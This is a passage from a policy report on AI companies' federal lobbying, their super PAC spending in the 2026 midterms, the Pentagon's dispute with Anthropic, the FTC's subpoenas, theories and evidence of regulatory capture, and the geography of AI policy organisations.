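Double counting may explain some of the difference. A company files its own report, and each outside lobbying firm it hires files another. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* notes that a company's own figure should already include what it paid those firms. Adding both kinds of report would put total federal lobbying in 2025 at about $6.2 billion, but LegiList's corrected total is $5.33 billion. If POGO added both kinds, its totals are too high. Its growth rates could still be about right, and the companies' own figures also show rapid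 growth, from $2.15 million to $4.42 million in a year.

OpenAI's for-profit and nonprofit arms filed separately in 2025, according to Axios (2025), and the table includes only the for-profit arm for that year.

Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company. That is more than three-quarters of POGO's combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. In 2025 Meta spent $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry. But much of Meta's lobbying is about children's online safety, privacy and other matters that have little to do with frontier AI, so its total is a weaker measure of lobbying on AI policy than Anthropic's.

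Lobbyists in almost every industry now work on AI. More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on it at least once in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). Some of this money paid for lobbying against AI companies. The recording industry, for instance, lobbied for a bill that would make people and companies liable for unauthorised digital copies of performers.

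Campaign Legal Center puts the value of both OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion, so a few million dollars is a small expense for them. The same amount would be a sacrifice for safety groups and universities, which have far less to spend.

### What the disclosures leave out

A company's lobbying report lists subjects, bills and the parts of government contacted. It doesn't have to give the company's position, the officials its lobbyists met or how much it spent on each subject. Nvidia and Anthropic both lobbied on export controls in the third quarter of 2025, for example, but it would be hard to tell from their reports alone that Nvidia wanted looser limits on chip sales and Anthropic supported strict ones.

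The totals are also rough. Companies report a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, and they can choose among three accounting methods that define lobbying differently. An employee who spends less than 20% of their working time on lobbying generally doesn't have to register. The totals exclude most advertising, grants to think tanks and donations to campaign groups. They also exclude a chief executive's dinner with the president, unless the company treats the cost as lobbying.

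Published counts of the same company's lobbying spending can differ, so small differences between companies are unreliable, though the general increase is reliable. For the first quarter of 2026, Axios's *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) put Google at $2.9 million, while Tech Oversight's list has $4.1 million for Alphabet, Google's parent. For the third quarter of 2025, the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* put Anthropic at $1.18 million, while Axios put it at $1 million.

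### How the companies differ on regulation

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Most of it is, but Anthropic is an important exception. It has lobbied on AI safety standards and in 2025 endorsed California's SB 53, which OpenAI opposed, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Anthropic ramps up lobbying efforts as AI firms grapple with regulation* (2026).

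OpenAI's position is harder to classify. Altman asked Congress for licences in 2023, and two years later the company asked for relief from state laws. These requests could be consistent if OpenAI wants one federal regulator and no others. But federal licences did not exist in 2025 and were not close to being adopted, so relief from state laws would in practice have meant less regulation.

Each company tends to favour rules that burden it less than its competitors. Nvidia cares most about where it can sell its chips. Meta has given away many of its models for anyone to download, so it would find it hard to comply with rules that hold a developer responsible for what strangers do with a model. Anthropic may be sincere about safety, but it sells no chips, so limits on chip sales do it little harm and could hold back its Chinese rivals.

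According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic disclosed lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity, safety standards and military procurement. OpenAI's subjects that quarter included copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. Copyright matters to OpenAI because authors and newspapers have sued it for training models on their work.

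### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

The companies and their investors spent far more on elections than on lobbying. Campaign Legal Center, which wants to end unlimited election spending, counted more than $180 million in contributions from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and related groups before the 2026 midterms. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Campaign Legal Center says the AI donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry, which had used the same method to resist regulation.

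Leading the Future, the fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, is the largest of these networks. It planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect supporters of lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

Leading the Future's main opponent is Public First, which supports candidates who want safety rules. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded it. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the advocacy groups that Open Philanthropy funded. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026, less than a sixth of what Leading the Future planned to spend.

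In April Anthropic also set up an ordinary political action committee, as large companies normally do. The committee can give directly to candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that employees fund it with voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year each, and that it planned to support both parties.

The two networks fought hardest over one House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI, ran in the Democratic primary. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. The networks spent $21.3 million on the race, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, The Intercept, 2026; summarised in Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

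Leading the Future could count Bores's defeat as a win and a warning to other legislators. It is less clear that its money caused the defeat, since Public First was spending to help Bores and Lasher was a strong candidate with local backing. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", which Leading the Future may have wanted to avoid.

After the primaries, Leading the Future became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. The Intercept reported that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's questions.

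The November results were poor for the industry. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had supported lost, as did the super PACs' largest bet of the general election, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, the rival network, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it had an interest in saying so. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that anger about data centres had helped them in important races.

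*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, and that their side lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides of those races and $28.3 million on the winning sides. But The Intercept found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Unless that share rose sharply in the last week of the campaign, most of the $74.7 million probably came from cryptocurrency groups.

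The industries don't accept that they lost. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that their super PACs won every race in seats that were already safe. Those victories don't show that money changes results. They may still help the companies, because a member of Congress who was always going to win may be more willing to take a donor's call. The spending can also frighten candidates who see what happened to Bores. Both effects would be hard to detect in election results.

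### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Companies that work closely with the government also become easier for it to punish. Anthropic had put its Claude models on the Pentagon's classified networks before most of its competitors did. Its terms forbade using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write contracts that allowed any lawful use of AI, and the department and Anthropic could not agree.

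The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses its tools. Officials said the limits were unnecessary because they had no intention of spying on Americans or letting weapons act without human involvement. They feared a commander might have to call a San Francisco company during a crisis to ask whether an operation complied with its terms. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon and now helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, publicly attacked Amodei's character. Other officials called the company "woke".

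Anthropic replied that it supported almost everything the military wanted to do and had never tried to veto an operation. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law was out of date, because the government can legally buy large amounts of data about Americans and AI could assemble it into a detailed picture of almost anyone. Anthropic thought that if the Pentagon really didn't want these uses, it could easily agree to rule them out.

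On 27 February 2026, after a deadline passed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some of them up to six months to switch. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems. Altman said the agreement had similar limits, but OpenAI also accepted the Pentagon's wording about lawful use, and critics doubted that the limits would hold.

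Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its opinions. A federal judge in San Francisco suspended the measures later that month. In a separate case in April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of the supply-chain designations while it considered that case.

The Pentagon had a reasonable case for choosing another supplier, since it must be able to rely on what it buys. The supply-chain label is much harder to defend. Cancelling Anthropic's contract would have cost the company up to $200 million, but the label also threatened its business with every company that sells to the Pentagon. It is difficult to see how a model could be safe enough for agencies to keep using for six months and also endanger national security.

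The dispute also drove up Anthropic's lobbying costs. The company spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier. That quarter it lobbied on military procurement, supply-chain risk and "acceptable use policy", among other subjects. Some of the growth in AI lobbying is therefore defensive rather than an attempt to weaken regulation.

Three months later, in June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which took its models offline and hurried to negotiate. OpenAI also had to delay its latest model because of the government. Both companies spent more on lobbying that quarter than in any previous one. Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and officials from the White House, Commerce and the Treasury. In September Amodei returned to the White House to sign Trump's safety accord.

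### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It had been investigating possible violations of consumer protection law since the summer. The FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

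A subpoena isn't an accusation, and the commission had not announced any charges by then. But Anthropic warned that the investigation could be expensive and could force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can impose a 20-year order and seek large fines if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order.

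The FTC does not need a new AI law to act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include broken public promises. Lawyers may respond by advising companies to promise less and write less down, which would leave the government with worse information.

In July the same agency proposed the theory that would help the companies escape laws like Colorado's, around the time it was starting to investigate two of them. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force that companies must report incidents to. A company that reports a failure is therefore informing a man who can investigate it for that failure and who may also decide how hard the government fights the state laws the company dislikes.

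## Whether the exchange gives industry control over policy

Anthropic does not run the government, which within a single year banned it from federal contracts, placed it under export controls and subpoenaed it. But AI companies can lose individual disputes and still have more say over the rules than anyone else. Critics call this regulatory capture, the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's.

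### How capture is supposed to work

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory in 1971, concluding that industries generally acquire regulation and use it for their own benefit. For example, established firms may welcome a licensing requirement because it keeps out new competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) combines this with Mancur Olson's explanation of why the public rarely stops such industries. Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million people $1 a year and gives five companies $60 million each. Nobody will travel to Washington to save a dollar, but each company can sensibly spend millions to keep the rule.

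Later scholars added the opposite case, in which an industry gets officials to write rules that are too weak or to stop enforcing them. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling. The agency accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from oil companies, and it rubber-stamped inspection reports. The Obama administration abolished it after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in 2010.

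Frontier AI has no federal regulator of that kind yet, so companies have to influence the people still deciding the rules. They can do this by setting the agenda, supplying information, building personal ties and funding those who give advice. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) collects examples of all four from interviews with policy experts.

A company sets the agenda when it publishes its own safety policy and officials start from that policy and discuss how to improve it. More expensive options, such as making developers pay for any harm, may never come up. Companies can also shift the argument to technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military will always know better.

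Information gives companies influence because officials often can't check it. OpenAI, for instance, published much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. What a company does share can be accurate and still serve its interests. The same staffer remembered a cryptocurrency exchange sending former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime to a hearing. They gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited their new employer.

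Personal ties can influence policy through trust and through officials' hopes of a job. An aide who helped write AI policy can join a company and call former colleagues, who will probably answer. They may also avoid annoying a company that could hire them later. Senator Chuck Schumer's top aide became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. Nobody has shown that Microsoft got the second seat because of the hire.

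Companies that fund advice, like other donors, can pick researchers who already agree with them and pay for their professorships, events or reports. Many academics also depend on companies for the computing power to study large models. At a conference on fairness in AI, one researcher asked a small group of strong critics of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large percentage had.

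### What would count as evidence

Officials also get good advice through the same four routes, so Wei and colleagues say that a policy outcome counts as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence produced it. This excludes bad policies that officials devised on their own and good policies that a company suggested.

Both parts are hard to establish. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews said AI regulation should prevent harm, but the interviewees named 14 goals in all, including innovation and competitiveness. A policy that serves one goal may damage another. As for influence, Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule can match a group's wishes even if that group hasn't captured the regulator. Officials may have read the same evidence or already wanted the same thing.

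Some kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

- If a company supplied ordinary expertise, independent specialists should be able to confirm what it said.
- If officials honestly agreed with the company, they should have held that view before it approached them, and should keep it when the company's interests change.
- If the company captured them, they are more likely to have reversed their position after private contact, without a reason that independent specialists find convincing.

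Successive drafts and emails would be the best evidence of industry influence, because they could show who asked for a change and why officials accepted it. Without them, even a close match between a company's request and the final law is ambiguous. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) points out that Google asked the European Union in 2021 to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, and that the final law exempts much of it. But nonprofit groups and independent programmers also wanted an exemption, so Google's request may not have been the reason for it.

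### What the experts said

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, five with academics and researchers, and six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The other four were with policy experts in Europe, including one in Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI.

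| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or otherwise influencing researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
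| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties to journalists | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly feared that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the possibility, raised in Stigler's theory, that companies would use regulation against their competitors.

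Interviews are a sensible way to study private meetings, but the table shows how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often it changed a decision. The researchers showed the experts a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. They did not choose the experts at random, and they interviewed them before AI companies and investors had put large sums into elections.

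The study is also connected to the dispute it examines. Wei was a fellow at RAND, whose Technology and Security Policy Center did the study with money from RAND's donors. Good Ventures has funded that center, and Senator Cruz's complaint about RAND partly concerned its donors. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but they deserve the same scrutiny as other policy advice.

### Attempts to measure influence on policy

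The Trump administration asked for public comments before writing its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *Whose Voice Counts* (2026) compares the topics in those comments with the plan's. Individuals were strongly concerned about how AI would affect people's lives, while other commenters wrote more about its development. The plan mostly covered the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development.

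This shows whose concerns the plan matches, but not why it matches them. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order before the comments came in, so his officials probably didn't need companies to persuade them that lighter regulation was better. The companies also didn't all want the same thing. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) found that the private sector broadly supported light regulation but was "far from monolithic".

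In Europe, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) similarly compared the European Commission's proposals to loosen EU digital laws, including the AI Act, with the lobbying positions of large technology companies. They concluded that the companies had shaped the proposals. An article-by-article match is stronger evidence of influence than a shared topic, but it can't show what the Commission would have proposed without the lobbying. The large computational studies of American rulemaking that Tran and colleagues review found at best weak links between commenters' requests and the final rules.

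Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles and counted 249 instances. Two people read each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion.

The results depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Birhane and colleagues found lobbying in 40% of 25 articles that experts had collected because they concerned regulation and capture, but in only 3% of 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search. They also count breaking privacy or copyright law as a mechanism of capture, although a company that breaks a law has not necessarily gained any influence over it. They say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their work is more useful as a checklist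 for investigators than as evidence that companies control policy.

Governments often adopt the industry's arguments for reasons of their own, which people tend to overlook when they apply Stigler's theory. A president who wants new data centres and a lead over China may favour the same policy as an AI company without any pressure from it. The public could still be worse off, but stricter lobbying rules would not change the president's position.

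### When safety becomes an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge look at how companies can use safety work to avoid regulation. One of their examples is evaluations, which test what a model can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each promised to add protections if their tests show that a model has reached a certain level of danger. They present the tests as rigorous enough for this purpose. But when legislators propose binding rules, companies say the science of testing is too new.

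Dario Amodei of Anthropic made this argument in 2024 about SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced AI models. He wrote that the "nascency" of evaluations was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had also told the US government in 2023 that testing was nascent and that the government should help develop it. Companies then help fund the research, which makes their voluntary promises look more scientific while legislators wait for the science to mature.

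Both claims can be true. A company can replace a bad test within weeks, whereas Congress may take years to correct a bad law. The argument becomes suspicious if companies never consider the science mature enough for a binding rule, so legislators could ask each company what result would make it accept one. Anthropic did not object to every rule. In August 2024 it told California's governor that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, and it endorsed the state's next frontier AI bill a year later. Yew and Judge say they are not arguing that the safety techniques are ineffective.

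They also compare outside evaluators to the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for the ratings, so the agencies had a reason to rate the bonds favourably. The Trump administration's demand that frontier developers hire their own auditors repeats that arrangement, because an auditor who finds too many problems may not be hired again.

Safety can also be an argument for too much regulation. Metcalf (2025) warns in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* that powerful organisations could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly, and sees "enormous potential" for this in AI. This concern is closer to Stigler's theory than to what most of Wei's experts feared. A company's talk of safety is therefore weak evidence by itself of whose interests a bill serves. The bill's details, such as whom it exempts and who has to pay, are better evidence.

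### Did fear of catastrophe help the leading companies?

In May 2023, two weeks after Sam Altman asked Congress to require licences for powerful AI models, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many critics concluded that the leading companies were using a distant danger to protect their position.

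Part of the charge is that large companies can easily afford licensing costs that start-ups may not be able to. A $5 million licence adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but doubles the cost of a $5 million one. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies to AI an old theory about alcohol laws, in which Baptists want to ban Sunday sales for moral reasons and bootleggers support them because a ban is good for business. In its account, AI safety advocates are the Baptists, who can be sincere and still help companies that want less competition.

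Critics also say that while officials worried about extinction, they neglected discrimination, surveillance and the treatment of workers. In a related criticism, the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that the government's 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic showed officials letting industry expertise lead regulation.

The accusation about licensing looks weaker than it did in 2023. Congress has not passed a licensing law, and by 2025 OpenAI was asking for relief from state laws. A licence would also do little to keep out small firms if it applied only to the most expensive models. An economist told Wei and colleagues that the argument about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" to training runs that cost a billion dollars. Companies could still benefit from a law that copied what they already do, because their competitors would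 have to catch up.

People worried about catastrophe have also supported rules that most leading companies opposed. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction, co-sponsored SB 1047. AI Now, which criticises the safety community's approach, acknowledges that much of the industry fought even this narrow bill. The governor vetoed it. Since then, investors and executives have spent far more to defeat supporters of AI regulation than Anthropic has given to help them. The industry would be unlikely to spend so much to end the debate about catastrophe if it had planned the whole debate for its own benefit.

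Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* argues that the quarrel between the AI ethics and AI safety camps has distracted both from companies that oppose regulation altogether. It mentions that lobbyists for the investor Marc Andreessen told officials that researchers had "resolved" interpretability, the problem of understanding how a model reaches its answers. The claim was false, and someone worried about biased hiring software would want officials to know that, as would someone worried about an uncontrollable model.

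The evidence is mixed on whether concern about catastrophe draws attention away from other harms. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025. The number of safety papers rose from about 600 a year to more than 2,000. Throughout, the most common subjects were discrimination and hate speech, and false or unreliable information. Malicious uses, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, were much less common. Concern about catastrophe therefore did not push discrimination out of technical research.

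Some present harms did get very little attention. Only 10 of roughly 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with AI's effects on people's thinking and mental health, such as addiction to chatbots. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies have little reason to study how to make people use their products less, and that academics tend to follow the companies' interests. They admit that this explanation relies heavily on their own perception.

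Evidence of what Congress neglected has to come from its own record rather than from research papers. That record suggests that neither camp got much, though the one focused on present harms did slightly better than the one focused on catastrophic risk. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Congress has passed nothing comparable on catastrophic risk. Opposition to regulation in general seems to have hindered both camps more than competition between them did, although officials have limited time and one subject can displace another.

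### Did safety advocates capture officials instead?

Conservatives and technology investors often make the opposite accusation. The National Interest's *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership* describes a well-financed lobby that spreads fear and blocks the benefits of AI. The theory of capture allows for this. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that capture need not be corrupt and that many groups besides AI companies would have reasons to seek it. Lawyers, teachers and doctors, for instance, might want a regulator to protect their work from automation.

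Safety advocates have used all four routes. They helped put extreme risks on the agenda, supplied ideas for Biden's executive order, placed fellows in government offices and funded think tanks. Politico's 2023 investigation of those fellowships gave the accusation much of its force.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, helps explain how such a group can come to agree without anyone giving orders. It examines the group's "epistemic culture", meaning how members produce and share what they regard as knowledge. Ideas spread through career advice, online forums, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. A young researcher could find the subject on a forum, get advice from a group that shares its assumptions and then win a prize for working on it.

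Much of this happened outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers escaped some of academia's problems by working outside it but may also have lost some of its strengths. Officials risk relying on several advisers who seem independent but all learned from the same few sources. But a shared education, which economists and lawyers also have, is different from control over policy.

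The same questions can be put to decisions that helped the industry and to one that safety advocates wanted:

| Decision | Who wanted it | Evidence of influence | Would officials have done it anyway? | Harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Safety researchers, among others | It included all six recommendations from a RAND official | Possibly | No clear evidence; Trump revoked it |
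| Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, 2025 | Some large AI companies and investors | Supporters lobbied for it | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | None, because it failed |
| Promise of licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, July 2025 | Nvidia | Officials made it within days of a meeting between Trump and Nvidia's chief executive | Probably not so soon, since they had imposed the licence requirement in April | Disputed |
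| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Much of the industry | Its topics matched the private sector's comments | Probably | Disputed |

Nvidia's case comes closest to capture. Officials reversed a recent decision after private contact, and Nvidia gained billions of dollars in possible sales. But David Sacks measured success by America's share of the chip market, so some officials may have already agreed with Nvidia. Whether people see the reversal as capture or good advice will depend on whether they think the sales strengthened China's military or kept China dependent on American technology.

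The case against safety advocates is weaker, mainly because they kept so little of what they won. In spring 2026 the Trump administration was pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills. Soon afterwards it began to consider government review of powerful models before release, an idea its officials had mocked, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. Officials under the advocates' control would not have fought the state bills. More likely, people who had ignored the advocates for years changed their minds because the models were getting better at carrying out cyberattacks.

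AI companies probably have more influence over federal policy than any other group outside government, but they lose too often to control it. Their influence is greatest when one company wants a specific favour from a few officials, and much weaker when Congress has to vote in public on something that voters and state governments dislike.

### Disclosure, waiting periods and public expertise

The easiest remedy is to require think tanks, witnesses and fellows to disclose who pays them, so that officials can seek advice from people with different funders. House committees already ask outside witnesses about federal grants and payments from foreign governments, but not about money from companies or private foundations. If the rule were extended, witnesses would have to disclose funding from Nvidia and Coefficient Giving alike.

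Most of Wei's experts doubted that transparency would be enough. One thought that publishing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly, while another thought existing lobbying disclosure laws were effective. Disclosure reveals a conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. A congressional aide may know that a company paid for a report and still have nothing else to read on the subject.

Cooling-off periods make former officials wait before they use their contacts. Federal law already stops senior officials from lobbying their old agency for at least a year after they leave. But the ban only covers attempts to influence that agency, so a former official can usually join a company immediately and advise its lobbyists behind the scenes. A rule barring CAISI's staff from working for any company whose models they had tested would close that gap for them, but it would make their jobs even harder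 to fill.

The government could pay people while they wait. At CAISI's top advertised salary, a year's pay for ten departing testers would cost nearly $2 million, which is about a fifth of the agency's budget but very little for the federal government. Better ethics offices would also help. An academic told Wei and colleagues that these offices review AI jobs less rigorously than jobs in older industries because they don't know what roles at AI companies involve.

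Public money for in-house experts would probably do the most good, because it would make government less dependent on industry, and the other routes of influence rely on that dependence. An agency with its own specialists and computers can check a company's claims, judge whether a rule is practical and notice what a report leaves out. CAISI's annual budget is only about a third more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Its specialists would still need some protection from political pressure, since the White House can ignore or suppress their findings.

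Dickinson would prefer to leave companies fewer rules and agencies to capture. He argues that lawmakers can't predict new technology well enough to write detailed rules for it, and that the rules they do write tend to protect established companies. He would rely mostly on general laws against fraud and injury, which judges can apply to new cases. These laws are harder for one industry to rewrite, and they need no new agency. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed, and a person suing an AI company would face the same shortage of independent experts and information that officials face now.

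## How much of the work remains in California and the states

The only American laws on frontier AI come from California, New York and Illinois, and many of the people who study the subject never left the Bay Area. AI policy work may therefore have simply grown faster in Washington, rather than moving there.

### Where fifteen leading organisations are

| Organisation | Founded | Main city | Main work in AI policy |
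|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 1948 | Santa Monica, California | Research for government |
| Center for a New American Security | 2007 | Washington | Defence and export controls |
| Foundation for American Innovation | 2014 | Washington (began in the Bay Area) | Right-leaning technology policy |
| Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | 2015 | Berkeley | Security and risk standards |
| AI Now Institute | 2017 | New York | Corporate power and workers |
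| GovAI | 2018 | London (began in Oxford) | Governance of advanced AI |
| CSET | 2019 | Washington | China, chips and talent |
| Stanford HAI | 2019 | Stanford | University research and the AI Index |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | 2021 | Arlington, near Washington | Competition with China |
| Institute for Progress | 2022 | Washington | Innovation and immigration |
| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | San Francisco | Severe risks |
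| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 2022 | Washington | Placement fellowships |
| METR | 2023 | Berkeley | Testing frontier models |
| IAPS | 2023 | Washington | Risks from frontier AI |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2023 | Washington | Advocacy |

Eight of the fifteen organizations have their main office in or near Washington, and four have theirs in the Bay Area. Nine opened in 2019 or later, and six of those chose Washington. Only the Foundation for American Innovation moved from the Bay Area to Washington. The list therefore shows a lot of growth in Washington, with very few organizations leaving California.

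A different choice of organisations could reverse the ranking. The Bay Area would lead by nine to eight if the count included OpenAI and Anthropic, which both do policy research in San Francisco, and three Berkeley groups that publicly supported California's frontier AI law (the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project). Also including Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment, CSIS and the Heritage Foundation would put Washington back in the lead.

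Classifying an organization by a single address can also be misleading. RAND counts as Californian in the table, but it does much of its AI policy work for federal officials and has a large office near Washington. The Center for AI Safety is in San Francisco but employs lobbyists in Washington.

The careers of the early researchers don't suggest a mass move to Washington either. Helen Toner settled there. Jack Clark and Amanda Askell left OpenAI for Anthropic, which is also in San Francisco, and Allan Dafoe went to Google DeepMind in London. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and later founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

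### Decisions that companies still make in San Francisco

People who think the Bay Area is still the centre of AI governance point out that governance, as Dafoe defined it, is broader than government. Companies decide whether to train a model, what to test it for, which safeguards to add and when to release it. If those decisions matter most, researchers who want to influence them should work near the people who make them.

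The companies' safety frameworks, in which they promise to add protections if a model becomes dangerous, are good evidence for this view. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's worked in practice. In February 2025 the company reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter protections. Its framework required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon and use it. In May Anthropic added the protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

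Anthropic had chosen the threshold, run the tests and decided what to do about the results, though no law required any of this at the time. A Washington think tank could have published an excellent paper on the same question and had less effect on the outcome than one of the company's researchers.

The companies also employ people to study wider questions. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team studies how people use its models, while its Frontier Red Team tests whether the models could help hackers or weapon-makers. Dean Ball joined OpenAI's Strategic Futures team in 2026. These researchers can see unreleased models and internal data, but their employers can change or end their work. Brundage left OpenAI partly because he wanted more freedom to publish, and the company then broke up the team he had led, which studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence.

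The independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, are both in Berkeley, near San Francisco. The British government's AI Security Institute opened an office in San Francisco after testing models from its base in London. According to UK AISI's *Announcing our San Francisco office*, it wanted to hire more specialists, work closely with its American counterpart and engage with AI researchers. That counterpart, CAISI, has advertised testing jobs in San Francisco as well as Washington. The world's AI safety institutes held their first meeting as a network in San Francisco in November 2024.

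This shows that technical work on governance still depends on the Bay Area, especially for staff, but not that the companies decide everything. Export controls led Anthropic to take its models offline in June 2026. Ball said on The Cognitive Revolution that the controls came with "about 90 minutes' notice". He lost access to a model he had been using for a regulatory case, and said it was the first time that users had gone backwards in what AI could do for them. Anthropic had decided to release the models, but officials in Washington were able to undo that decision in an afternoon.

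Making a decision is also different from doing research to inform it. A company's choice to release a model is governance, but it isn't policy research. The Bay Area can therefore remain the main place where people decide what to build, even if Washington becomes the main center for writing about what the rules should be.

### Why the states legislated first

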